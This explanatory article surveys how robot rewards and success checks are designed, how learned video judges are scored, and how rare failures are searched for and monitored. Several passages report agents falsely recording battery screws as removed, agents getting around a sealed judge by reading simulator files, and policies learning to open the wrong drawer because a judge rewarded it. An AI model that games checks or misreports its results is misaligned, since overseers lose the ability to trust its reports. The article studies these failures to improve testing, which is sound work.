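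*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested two new search methods that are identical except that one ranks candidates by the benchmark's own score and the other by a vision-language model's rating from video. They came first and second overall, so a model's rating can often replace a human-written score during the search. RDA was less consistent on the assistive and humanoid tasks, which are harder to judge from video.

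### What does a search cost?

Writing the code costs little compared with testing it. Eurekaverse is one example, although it writes practice terrain for four-legged robots rather than rewards. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees but takes 24 hours on eight graphics processors, according to Li and colleagues' survey of agents that write programs for physical systems.

For each humanoid task, RDA trained 40 policies for 10 million steps each. A real robot acting 50 times a second would need about three months of continuous practice to complete those 400 million steps. These searches therefore take place in simulation, and the simulator has to represent whatever the designer cares about. For example, no reward can teach a robot to avoid crushing boxes if the simulated boxes can't be crushed.

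Some methods save computation by avoiding part of the training. InterEvolve tests rewards on an existing general model of humanoid movement instead of training a new policy for each. It needed 2.1 hours per family of tasks on one graphics processor, and averaged 86.5% success, compared with 18.0% for a human-written reward. Another method is to compare rewards after brief training, but Li and colleagues report that this is unreliable while the policy still performs poorly.

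Success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. One reward that Eureka found in simulation produced a policy that did not walk on a real four-legged robot. A successor, DrEureka, added a safety instruction to the prompt and had the language model choose ranges of friction and other physical properties to vary during training. Its best policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed one.

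By late 2026, coding agents could set up the whole training process. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites agents whose policies reached 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a pin box. In HARBOR, agents write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts. On four real-robot tasks with ten trials each, policies trained in one simulator succeeded at most twice per task, while policies trained in three other simulators succeeded four to nine times. Agents may also skip the reward. In a sample of 1,489 attempts from *Embodied First Exam*, where agents could choose their approach, only six trained a policy. Most of the others controlled the robot directly or wrote a program to do so, but they still needed a success test.

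### When the model's own check is wrong

Li and colleagues collect cases in which a reward or check written by a model did not match the task's goal. In RoboGen, a reward meant for folding a chair encouraged the robot to unfold it. A reward search in AnyTask taught a robot to push objects it should have picked up. In a study of dismantling electric-car batteries, 11 of 13 failures on the harder task in one mode were false reports of success, in which the agent recorded screws as removed when they were still in place.

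A wrong success check does more harm when the agent keeps using it. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let frontier models practise on 330 simulated robot tasks and improve their own programs. In one run, the agent had to build its own success detector and tuned it on 16 episodes. The detector later reported success in 699 attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Each false success ended the attempt and went into the agent's memory as a fact. The run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

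This bad run shows why checking 16 examples isn't enough, especially if practice later produces kinds of failure that those examples didn't include. It was only one run, so we can't tell from it how often such detectors fail.

### What is left for the designer?

Language models can do much of the programming, including choosing reward terms, setting their weights and revising them after a failed run. The designer still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable, write down the unstated limits and make sure the simulator and the test can detect violations.

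Testing the success test is a new part of the designer's job, but it can take little effort. A designer can run the test on a few recorded episodes whose outcomes people already know. One recording of a proper vial insertion would have exposed ARCHIE's reversed check, because the program would have rejected the correct insertion, and one of a robot bumping the carrier would have exposed the missing contact rule. For the tea task, the recordings should include a crushed box, a box hidden behind others, and a box that falls out after a few seconds.

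Having different agents write the success test and the behaviour also helps. PyRUA-DataFarm, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, has one agent write the test and freezes it before another writes the robot's program. An independent reviewer then examines every episode before it becomes training data. On five real two-armed tasks, policies trained on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations.

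Benchmarks for coding agents now separate the roles too. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has agents build the full training process for a humanoid that must copy recorded movements, then scores the policy with a hidden test. Wang and colleagues likewise use a sealed judge that ignores the robot program's own claims of success. Some agents still got around the seal, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

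A separate judge can still be wrong if it gets poor evidence. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some of the task descriptions were inaccurate. The researchers noticed that outcomes were hidden when they watched the videos themselves, and they rendered the videos again from better angles.

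## Can a learned judge tell whether the task was done?

On a real robot, a program gets camera images rather than the tea's position, which it could look up in a simulator. Nobody knows how to write a rule that turns millions of pixel values into "the tea is in the bin", so a learned judge learns from examples what success looks like. In one step, it works out what the images show and whether that counts as success, which is convenient but makes its mistakes hard to trace.

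### From goal pictures to questions about video

The first judges of this kind were classifiers for a single task. An engineer collected pictures of the finished state, trained a neural network to tell them from other pictures, and rewarded the robot according to the network's estimated probability of success. Justin Fu and colleagues published a version of this method in 2018, and Avi Singh and colleagues adapted it to real robots in 2019. A robot that trains against a fixed classifier tends to find unfinished states that the classifier labels as finished, so both methods kept adding images of the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. In 2020 Serkan Cabi and colleagues trained a model on a small set of progress curves from reward sketching. Wan and colleagues note that the model could then score every moment of a much larger collection of videos.

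Judges like these usually needed new labels whenever the task or the camera changed. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by treating success detection as question answering. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model, on human labels to answer yes or no when given eight frames of video and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" The fine-tuned model handled new wordings and camera views better than detectors built for one domain.

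Newer judges are meant to work on any robot without further training. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL to score a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Public robot recordings are mostly successes, so they created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows no progress on "clean the pot on the stove". Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

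Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the training altogether. They show a general model the video so far, with a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The reward is

r = log P("True" | video so far, instruction)

The model computes this probability before it picks a word, so it doesn't have to state a percentage, which smaller open models do badly. On 150 successful episodes, r averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction (corresponding to a probability of about 19%) and −5.04 with an instruction from another task (about 0.6%), so the judge does respond to the instruction. But an instruction from another task is easier to distinguish from the correct one than an instruction that differs only in which drawer to open.

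| Judge | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal classifiers (2018–2019) | One image | Probability that the task is finished | Goal images for one task, plus images from the robot's attempts |
| Flamingo detector (2023) | Eight frames and a question | Yes or no | Human success labels for each domain |
| RoboReward (2026) | Video and instruction | Score from 1 to 5 | 45,072 scored episodes from many robots |
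| Robometer (2026) | Video frames and instruction | Progress at each frame, and a probability of success | Progress labels and comparisons between attempts |
| TOPReward (2026) | Video so far and instruction | Log-probability of "True" | None beyond the general model's own |

### Why do the accuracy figures disagree?

Chen and colleagues report an ROC-AUC of 0.965 on 279 attempts, close to the maximum of 1. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77.

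Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. *ROC-AUC*, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. A judge that scored every success 0.4 and every failure 0.1 would have a perfect AUROC, but with a pass mark of 0.5 it would reject everything and have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. AUROC therefore describes how well a judge could do with the right pass mark for the job.

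The test data matter at least as much. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested Robometer on two more sets of attempts, and *CriticHack* adds a fourth. The same judge gets very different results:

| Attempts judged by Robometer | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 279 on low-cost arms, from *TOPReward* | 0.930 | Not reported |
| 268 on low-cost SO-101 arms, from *RoboJev* | 0.777 | 67.7% |
| 459 from eight unfamiliar settings, from *RoboJev* | 0.818 | 59.8% |
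| 512 at opening a drawer in simulation, from *CriticHack* | 0.850 | Not reported |

The 0.965 comes from the same 279 attempts as the first row. The score behind it is more elaborate than the formula above and combines answers to several prompts.

Navasardyan and colleagues drew their attempts from 14 public sources to avoid depending on one laboratory. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In many older tests, researchers staged the failures or edited recordings to create them, so a judge could do well by recognising traces of the staging. The judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. RoboReward's larger model, which ranked first of 22 models on RoboReward's own benchmark, scored 0.62 here.

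Accuracy also depends heavily on what the camera has to show. Judges did well when success meant that an object visibly moved to a new place, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No judge exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact, where the decisive evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the video around that evidence raised the best judge's overall balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, but its accuracy on assembly rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. A majority vote of the three best judges did no better on those tasks. Four of the sources include force or sound recordings, which might settle such cases, but the judges saw only images.

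FailBench's best judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which is no longer a leading model. In Chen's tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 93% accuracy on the SO-101 arms from just four frames per attempt, but 78% and 79% on the unfamiliar settings. Newer models evidently still lose a lot of accuracy away from familiar setups, though we can't tell from these figures how much models have improved, because Chen's attempts differ from FailBench's.

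Sometimes a video doesn't show whether the task was done. Chen had a person label 200 videos from public collections, and the outcome was unclear in 65 of them. Most of the judges' accuracy figures exclude such cases, but anyone using a judge in a warehouse would have to decide how to handle them.

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 would badly distort a warehouse's measured success rate. Amazon's stowing robot succeeds in about 859 of every 1,000 attempts. If the judge were equally good at recognising successes and failures, it would accept about 661 of those successes and 32 of the failures, so its verdicts would give a success rate of 69% instead of 86%. Nearly two thirds of the roughly 300 attempts it flagged as failures would be good stows.

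### The same video in different words

A judge that reads instructions can also score the same video differently depending on how the instruction is worded. For *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 real-robot episodes and wrote about nine rewordings of each instruction, checking that the meaning stayed the same. In one example, a judge gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

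A judge contradicted itself if it scored an episode 1 or 2 under one wording of the instruction and 4 or 5 under another. The most disruptive rewordings changed the instruction from describing an action to describing a result, or the reverse. With these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61% of episodes, GPT-5.1 on 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. RoboReward's two models did so on 9% and 11%, but the test episodes come from RoboReward's own benchmark, which may favour them.

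A single contradiction among nine wordings is enough to count, so any one rewording is less likely to reverse a verdict: the chance is 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 10% for GPT-5.1 and about 5% for the other three. A warehouse that always used the same wording would not see the contradictions. But it could have picked a wording on which the judge performs badly, and an engineer who later reworded it for clarity would unintentionally change the reward.

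Averaging a judge's scores over several rewordings reduced contradictions but multiplied the number of queries. Jeung and colleagues also trained a small Qwen3-VL model with a penalty for scoring different wordings differently. Its contradiction rate fell from 20% to 6%. Some of that gain probably came simply from training on scored episodes, because RoboReward's smaller model, built on an open model of the same family and size, reached 9% without the penalty.

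### Choosing with a judge and training against it

Wan and colleagues describe a trade-off between a judge's *availability* and its *credibility*. Availability covers the resources a verdict requires, how early in an episode it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can infer about the task from a high score. A person's verdict is highly credible but requires a lot of resources. A hand-written rule requires few, but is credible only where its measurements and assumptions fit the task. A learned judge also requires few and works on almost any video, but its credibility depends on how similar the video is to its training data. Signals from inside the policy, such as its own uncertainty, require the fewest resources and are the least informative about the result.

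RoboJev, Chen's own judge, takes about a quarter of a second per episode, and the computing costs roughly $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts. Human reviewers are far slower and more expensive, so engineers use learned judges when they need thousands of verdicts. Wan and colleagues list four uses: filtering demonstrations before training, rewarding a policy during training, ranking possible actions while the robot works, and evaluating finished policies.

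In three of these uses, the judge looks at existing behaviour. If it wrongly approves one demonstration in 20, some bad demonstrations enter the training set, but the judge doesn't cause more to be produced. An imperfect judge was clearly useful when Jeung and colleagues had judges pick the best of 20 recorded attempts at a task. Random choice gave an average true score of 3.16 out of 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 3.98, and a perfect judge would have reached 4.56.

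Rewarding a policy is different because the policy changes in response to the scores. If a certain kind of failure scores well, the robot learns to fail that way more often, and the next round of training starts from that policy. The judge's accuracy on the original attempts then no longer describes its accuracy on the new ones. Wan and colleagues point out that statistical guarantees such as KnowNo's stop holding for the same reason.

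Selection can also run into this problem if the pool is large and the judge keeps only the few highest-scoring attempts. *CriticHack* ranked 20,992 attempts at opening a drawer by Robometer's score, and 13 of the top 16 had opened the wrong drawer.

### Does training against a judge work on a real robot?

To test this directly, Lee and colleagues had a robot arm practise two tasks with rewards from a person, from RoboReward's larger model or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google trained for robotics. They then ran 20 trials per task.

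Training with a person's rewards raised success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel from 5% to 75%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 90%. RoboReward's rewards raised success to 50% and 80%, and Gemini's to 10% and 45%. Rewards from a learned judge can therefore greatly improve a real robot's performance. It is less certain how far RoboReward falls short of a person, because the gap was five trials on the first task and two on the second. The two also used different reward scales, with the person giving 0 or 1 and RoboReward giving 1 to 5.

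In simulation, the same researchers found that more accurate judges led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They concluded that a judge's accuracy on recorded episodes is a good guide to its value as a reward. But they measured policies by success rate, which treats all failures alike.

### The drawer experiment

*CriticHack* separates wrong-object failures from other failures. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. A failed attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The outcomes came from the simulator, which the judge never saw.

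The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and the upper one in 14.1%. In most episodes it achieved nothing. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 episodes with Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward, and repeated the training five times. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9.

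A control run used the same policy, task and training method, but its reward was based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. Success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Only the reward differed, so the judge must have caused the extra wrong-drawer openings. RoboReward's larger model had the same effect as Robometer, even though it was trained on data that included videos paired with the wrong instruction.

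The researchers also ran the trained policies on a real arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials.

| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
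| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as the starting policy. The gap between the Robometer policies and those trained on true completion was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so its size is uncertain even though its direction is clear. The last row of the table shows a repair, described below.

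### Why training produced both outcomes

On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer scored successes only slightly higher than wrong-object failures, such as choosing the wrong drawer, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average over all episodes was just 0.32, because the robot usually did nothing that looked like progress.

Many training methods raise the expected score while penalising the policy for moving away from where it started. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of such training is

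new probability of an episode = old probability × exp(score / β) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger training. The table applies the formula with β = 0.5 and, for simplicity, gives every episode the average score of its type. The overall average implies a score of about 0.18 for the remaining failures.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score / 0.5) | Share × exp | Share after |
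|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 29.7% |
| Opens the upper drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23.0% |
| Any other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.3% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of the attempts that achieved nothing, roughly as they did in the experiment. With weak training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all episodes:

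rate of change of log(share) as 1/β increases from 0 = average score of the outcome − average score of all episodes

So a judge can rank success above every kind of failure, and the robot can still learn one of those failures from training on its scores. The formula only approximates real training, because training also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

Strong training can be worse. Its effect depends on which outcome gets the very highest scores. In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer tracking the success rate would notice that drop, but in the main experiment the rate rose, so the developer would have seen only an improvement.

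### How an AUROC of 0.850 hid the flaw

A developer might also have checked Robometer's accuracy beforehand. On the starting policy's episodes its AUROC was 0.850, which looks respectable. But 352 of the 424 failures were attempts that achieved little, and Robometer told those from successes easily, with an AUROC of 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each type:

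(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer opening above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. A rarer failure would be even harder to detect from the overall score. If wrong-object failures had been 1% of all failures, the same judge would have had an overall AUROC of 0.91.

*CriticHack* proposes a check that avoids this averaging. The developer runs the starting policy once, labels each episode by type of failure, and compares the judge's average score for each type with the average for the episodes that type could replace. For the drawer, those are all the episodes. The check needed between 120 and 512 episodes, few enough for a person to label by watching video.

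The check depends on comparing the right outcomes. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy picked a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the red cube. The researchers therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers had made the prediction in advance.

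The check covers only types of failure that somebody has thought to label, and the starting policy has to produce enough of these failures to give a reliable average. Damage as rare as the stowing robot's would occur only about once in 512 episodes.

### Putting the other drawer back

The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated episode, the software copies the final scene, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the video frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames show both drawers closed, so the attempt appears to have achieved nothing.

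With the new frames, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Putting these numbers into the formula with β = 0.5 gives 32% success and 11% wrong-drawer openings. In the experiment, success reached 31% and wrong-drawer openings stayed near their starting level, at 16%. The repaired policies also did well on the real arm. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-cube stacks fell to zero.

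Two simpler fixes failed. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also punished good attempts, because the robot often nudged other drawers on its way to opening the right one. Rendering the scene a second time without resetting the objects made no difference, which confirms that the improvement comes from the reset. Training a separate success classifier on a few hundred labelled episodes helped, but it requires the human or simulator labels that a learned judge is supposed to replace.

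Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, although the finished policy can run without one. It stops the robot from earning reward by moving the wrong object, but in a warehouse it would also hide harm to other goods. If the robot knocks over a jar while putting the tea in its bin, the reset stands the jar up again before the judge sees the scene. An operator would need a second check on the original scene to catch such harm, which can occur even in episodes that reach their goal.

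### A test with judges held out of training

These experiments cover little of what a warehouse would want to know. *CriticHack* tests two simulated tasks and one real one, and the failure it studies is visible on camera. It doesn't test training a policy against a judge that can't see contact or damage, although FailBench suggests that judges are weakest at assessing these. Chen has not yet tested RoboJev as a reward, and neither *RoboJev* nor *CriticHack* trains a robot against the strongest general models, so we don't know whether these judges' good results on recorded videos would hold when a robot trains against them.

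A test with held-out judges could fill some of this gap:

1. Collect several judges that differ in their training data and in the evidence they use, and keep some of them out of training.
2. Train a policy against one of the others, saving a copy at regular intervals.
3. Run new episodes with each copy, and score them with both the training judge and the held-out judges.
4. Have people or sensors establish the true outcome of a sample of episodes, recording the type of each failure.
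5. Look for the point at which the training judge's score keeps rising but the other scores, or the true outcomes, do not.

The training judge's score alone isn't enough to detect the problem. In *CriticHack*, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 for the policy trained directly on Robometer and by 0.127 for the one trained on the re-rendered version, but only the first policy opened the wrong drawer more often.

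The test depends on the held-out judges making different mistakes. Navasardyan and colleagues compared the errors of each pair of judges and found that, on average, both were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. A second judge would therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes, but not the ones they share. Robometer and RoboReward, for example, both scored the wrong drawer about as highly as the right one. If a policy had trained on Robometer with RoboReward as the only held-out judge, the two scores would probably have risen together.

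A judge can also depend on another judge through its training data. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol helped label about a fifth of the episodes that RoboJev learned from, so they would be poor choices for checking a policy trained against RoboJev. A force sensor in the gripper or a person who opens the box afterwards uses evidence that none of these models has, so either would be a better held-out judge of damage, even if it could examine only a small sample.

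## Why does robustness to rare failures depend on the specification?

A small test sample will usually miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and the harm will seldom occur in training either. Engineers therefore train the policy under difficult conditions, search for conditions in which it fails, and monitor it for problems during operation. They have to define failure before they can use any of these methods.

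### Robust in what respect?

To call a robot robust is to say that some property holds across a range of conditions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give this a convenient form. Let x be the starting condition of an episode, such as the contents of the bin, and let Z stand for everything left to chance. People supply a function C that equals 1 if the episode counts as a catastrophic failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is then

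p = E[C(x, Z)]

The goal of training for robustness is to lower the probability of failure. A search looks for conditions that lead to failure, and a run-time monitor is designed to predict failure before the episode ends. In the experiments, a simulated car fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid fails if its head drops below a set height.

Suppose an engineer sets C = 1 whenever the tea does not end up in the bin. If the robot puts the tea in the bin but cracks a jar, the episode still has C = 0. A million tests would estimate p very precisely, but cracked jars would not raise the estimate. The search for failures would discard those episodes as successes. Training on the failures it did find might make the robot crack more jars, if it learned to push harder.

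Some detectors learn only what normal episodes look like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. They still depend on the specification, because someone has to choose the normal episodes and usually chooses the successful ones. If the specification counts episodes with crushed boxes as successful, the detector will treat crushing a box as normal.

### How much should a rare harm weigh?

A criterion can include a harm and still give it too little weight. Suppose a warehouse operator is choosing between two policies, and scores a success as 1 and an ordinary failure as 0.

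| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 95.00% | 95.10% |
| Ordinary failure | 5.00% | 4.89% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 0.01% |
| Average score if a catastrophe scores 0 | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| Average score if a catastrophe scores −10 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Average score if a catastrophe scores −1,000 | 0.950 | 0.851 |

If a catastrophe costs no more than an ordinary failure, policy B wins, because it gains ten successes for every catastrophe. The choice reverses when the penalty exceeds

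gain in success ÷ rate of catastrophe = 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 10

For a catastrophe that happens once in a million attempts, the same gain in success would require a penalty above 1,000.

These are only the points at which the choice changes. The penalty should be based on the harm. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The tolerable accident rate is then one per 100 million miles. A company that valued accidents differently would have a different tolerable rate for the same car.

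Even the right penalty has little effect on training if the catastrophe never occurs during training. In a round of 600 practice attempts, policy B would have a 94% chance of causing no catastrophe, and the robot would learn only from the extra successes. If one did occur, a penalty of 1,000 would lower the round's average score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where the highest possible average is 1. Such an erratic signal is hard to learn from, which is one reason engineers deliberately search for rare failures.

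### A punctured can in New Jersey

In December 2018, a can of bear repellent released concentrated capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers, in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, and 24 workers went to hospital. Local officials first said that the can had fallen from a shelf, and later that an automated machine had punctured it. Their statement, as the press quoted it, did not identify the type of machine or suggest that a learned policy was involved, although many headlines blamed a robot. The accident is therefore useful here only as a test of criteria.

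The outcome classes that Amazon later published for its stowing robot would have recorded the event without showing how serious it was. If a robot arm had pierced the can, the attempt would have counted as "damage", like a book with a folded page. If the can had fallen and a vehicle had run over it, the attempt would have counted as a drop, like a fallen towel. In that case the harm would also have come after the stowing episode ended, so no score for the episode could have included it.

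A criterion that covered the accident would have to depend on what the item contains. It might forbid machines from gripping, dropping or driving over a pressurised can of irritant, and require nearby vehicles to stop whenever one falls. A simpler rule would keep such cans away from automated handling, much as the person who loads Amazon's stowing robot already removes liquids. Either rule works only if someone has recorded the hazard in the product data. A general limit on force might have prevented a gripper from puncturing the can, but it would not have made vehicles avoid a can on the floor.

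### Searching for failures

Once people have written the criterion, software can look for conditions that violate it. *Falsification* uses the temporal-logic margin, which turns negative when an episode breaks a rule. The search tries to find

the starting condition x with the lowest margin(rule, episode that starts from x)

Suppose the rule is to place the item securely and never press harder than 40 newtons. In tight bins the robot presses harder, which also leaves the item deeper inside.

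| Free space in the bin | Placement margin | Highest force | Force margin | Margin for the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.60 | 30 N | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 cm | 0.70 | 36 N | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 cm | 0.80 | 42 N | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the rule includes both the placement requirement and the force limit, the margin shrinks as the bin gets tighter, so the search moves towards tight bins and finds the violation. If the engineer leaves out the force limit, only the placement margin remains, and it is smallest in the roomiest bin. The search then moves away from the dangerous cases and misses the violation, so the robot passes.

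*Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely way a system could fail. A learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a slip of the gripper or an error in a camera reading. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so two slips with a probability of 0.1 each (0.01 together) score better than a single jolt with a probability of 0.001. The algorithm also receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure, though the penalty is smaller if the episode came close to one. The specification determines both what counts as a failure and how closeness to failure is measured.

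Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that works when each test shows only whether the agent failed. After 300,000 episodes of training, their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so its own failures were too few to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, and the researchers used records from those versions to train a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting condition. To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

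| Median number of episodes | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find a crash in the driving simulator | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| To find a fall by the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The savings are medians across five agents, so they don't exactly equal the ratios in the table. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

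The predictor can also help to estimate how often an agent fails, provided the calculation corrects for testing so many difficult cases. Suppose 1% of bins are nearly full, and the robot damages something in 1% of those and in none of the others. The true rate of damage is 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary tests would most likely find none. If nearly full bins make up half of the 1,000 tests instead, the robot should damage something in about five. Each of those five is weighted by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, because the tests included nearly full bins 50 times as often as they normally occur. The estimate is then 5 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

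With this correction, Uesato and colleagues estimated the true rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, using 14 times fewer episodes for driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. If early versions of a stowing robot mostly drop items and the finished version's worst fault is crushing them, the predictor will direct testing to the wrong bins. The predictor also learns its definition of failure from the old records, so a company that logged only whether each item reached its bin could not use those logs to predict damage.

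Recent robot work also uses *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a framework that automatically red-teams Google's robot models to find weaknesses. VeoEval, one of the systems in Wan and colleagues' survey, tests policies inside a video model that simulates ordinary, unfamiliar and adversarial scenes. A person then scores the policy's success in each generated video, so damage counts only if that person's criterion includes it.

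### Watching the robot while it works

A run-time monitor is meant to catch a failure early enough to stop the robot. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for tasks with several stages, where the same image can mean different things. If an object is on the table, the robot may not have reached for it yet, or may have just missed it. The monitor therefore uses both recent images and the movements the policy is about to make. A model trained to predict the results of actions turns these into a compact description of what should happen next, and a second network computes a failure score between 0 and 1 from the sequence of descriptions.

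Each training episode is labeled only as a success or a failure as a whole, and every moment in it gets that label. The alarm threshold is then set from separate successful episodes, using a form of conformal prediction. On three simulated benchmarks, balanced accuracy was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78, with the lowest on household tasks that averaged more than 8,000 steps. On real robots, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93.

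The detector's labels and threshold both depend on the success criterion. If people label an episode as a success even though a box was crushed, the detector learns that crushing is compatible with success. If such episodes also appear in the data used to set the threshold, any alarm they cause counts as false, and the threshold is set higher to prevent it.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. For the shortest tasks, the best setting allowed false alarms in up to 2% of successful episodes. At that rate, a robot that makes 224 successful stows an hour could raise four or five false alarms an hour. Nomagic's chief scientist thinks even one call for help an hour is often too many. The detector can also be inaccurate on a policy that behaves unlike the one it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a policy called ACT and tested it on the more capable π0.5,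 the AUROC was only 0.56. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovered from mistakes in ways that were absent from the training data, so the detector flagged those recoveries as failures.

Another kind of monitor checks each action before the robot carries it out. *LEASH* (2026) tests such a system on RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks with hazards. Each run is labeled as harmful, a safe success, or safe but incomplete. A run counts as harmful if the robot carries a knife over someone's hand, even if nobody gets hurt, and as a safe success if the robot refuses a harmful instruction in time.

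The system checks the task and each proposed action, and checks again whenever the robot is about to open its gripper or pour. Li and colleagues report that these checks lowered the harm rate of GPT-6 Astra from 11.23% to zero, and that of the weaker GPT-6 Luna from 61.23% to 12.68%. The rate of safe success also rose, so the improvement did not come simply from stopping the robot more often. All the checks apply one written safety policy, so they protect only against hazards that the policy covers. A harm rate of zero on 92 tasks also gives little information about harms that occur once in 10,000 attempts.

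### Do policies that complete more tasks cause less harm?

Li and colleagues warn that "success is not safety", and several benchmarks now measure the two separately. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks of two existing simulated benchmarks and checks each episode against up to eight additional rules. The rules forbid, for example, contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object more than 5 mm, and tilting a held object more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies each completed over 90% of the tabletop tasks but broke at least one rule in 18–28% of episodes. On the kitchen tasks, each policy broke a rule in 38–56% of its successful episodes.

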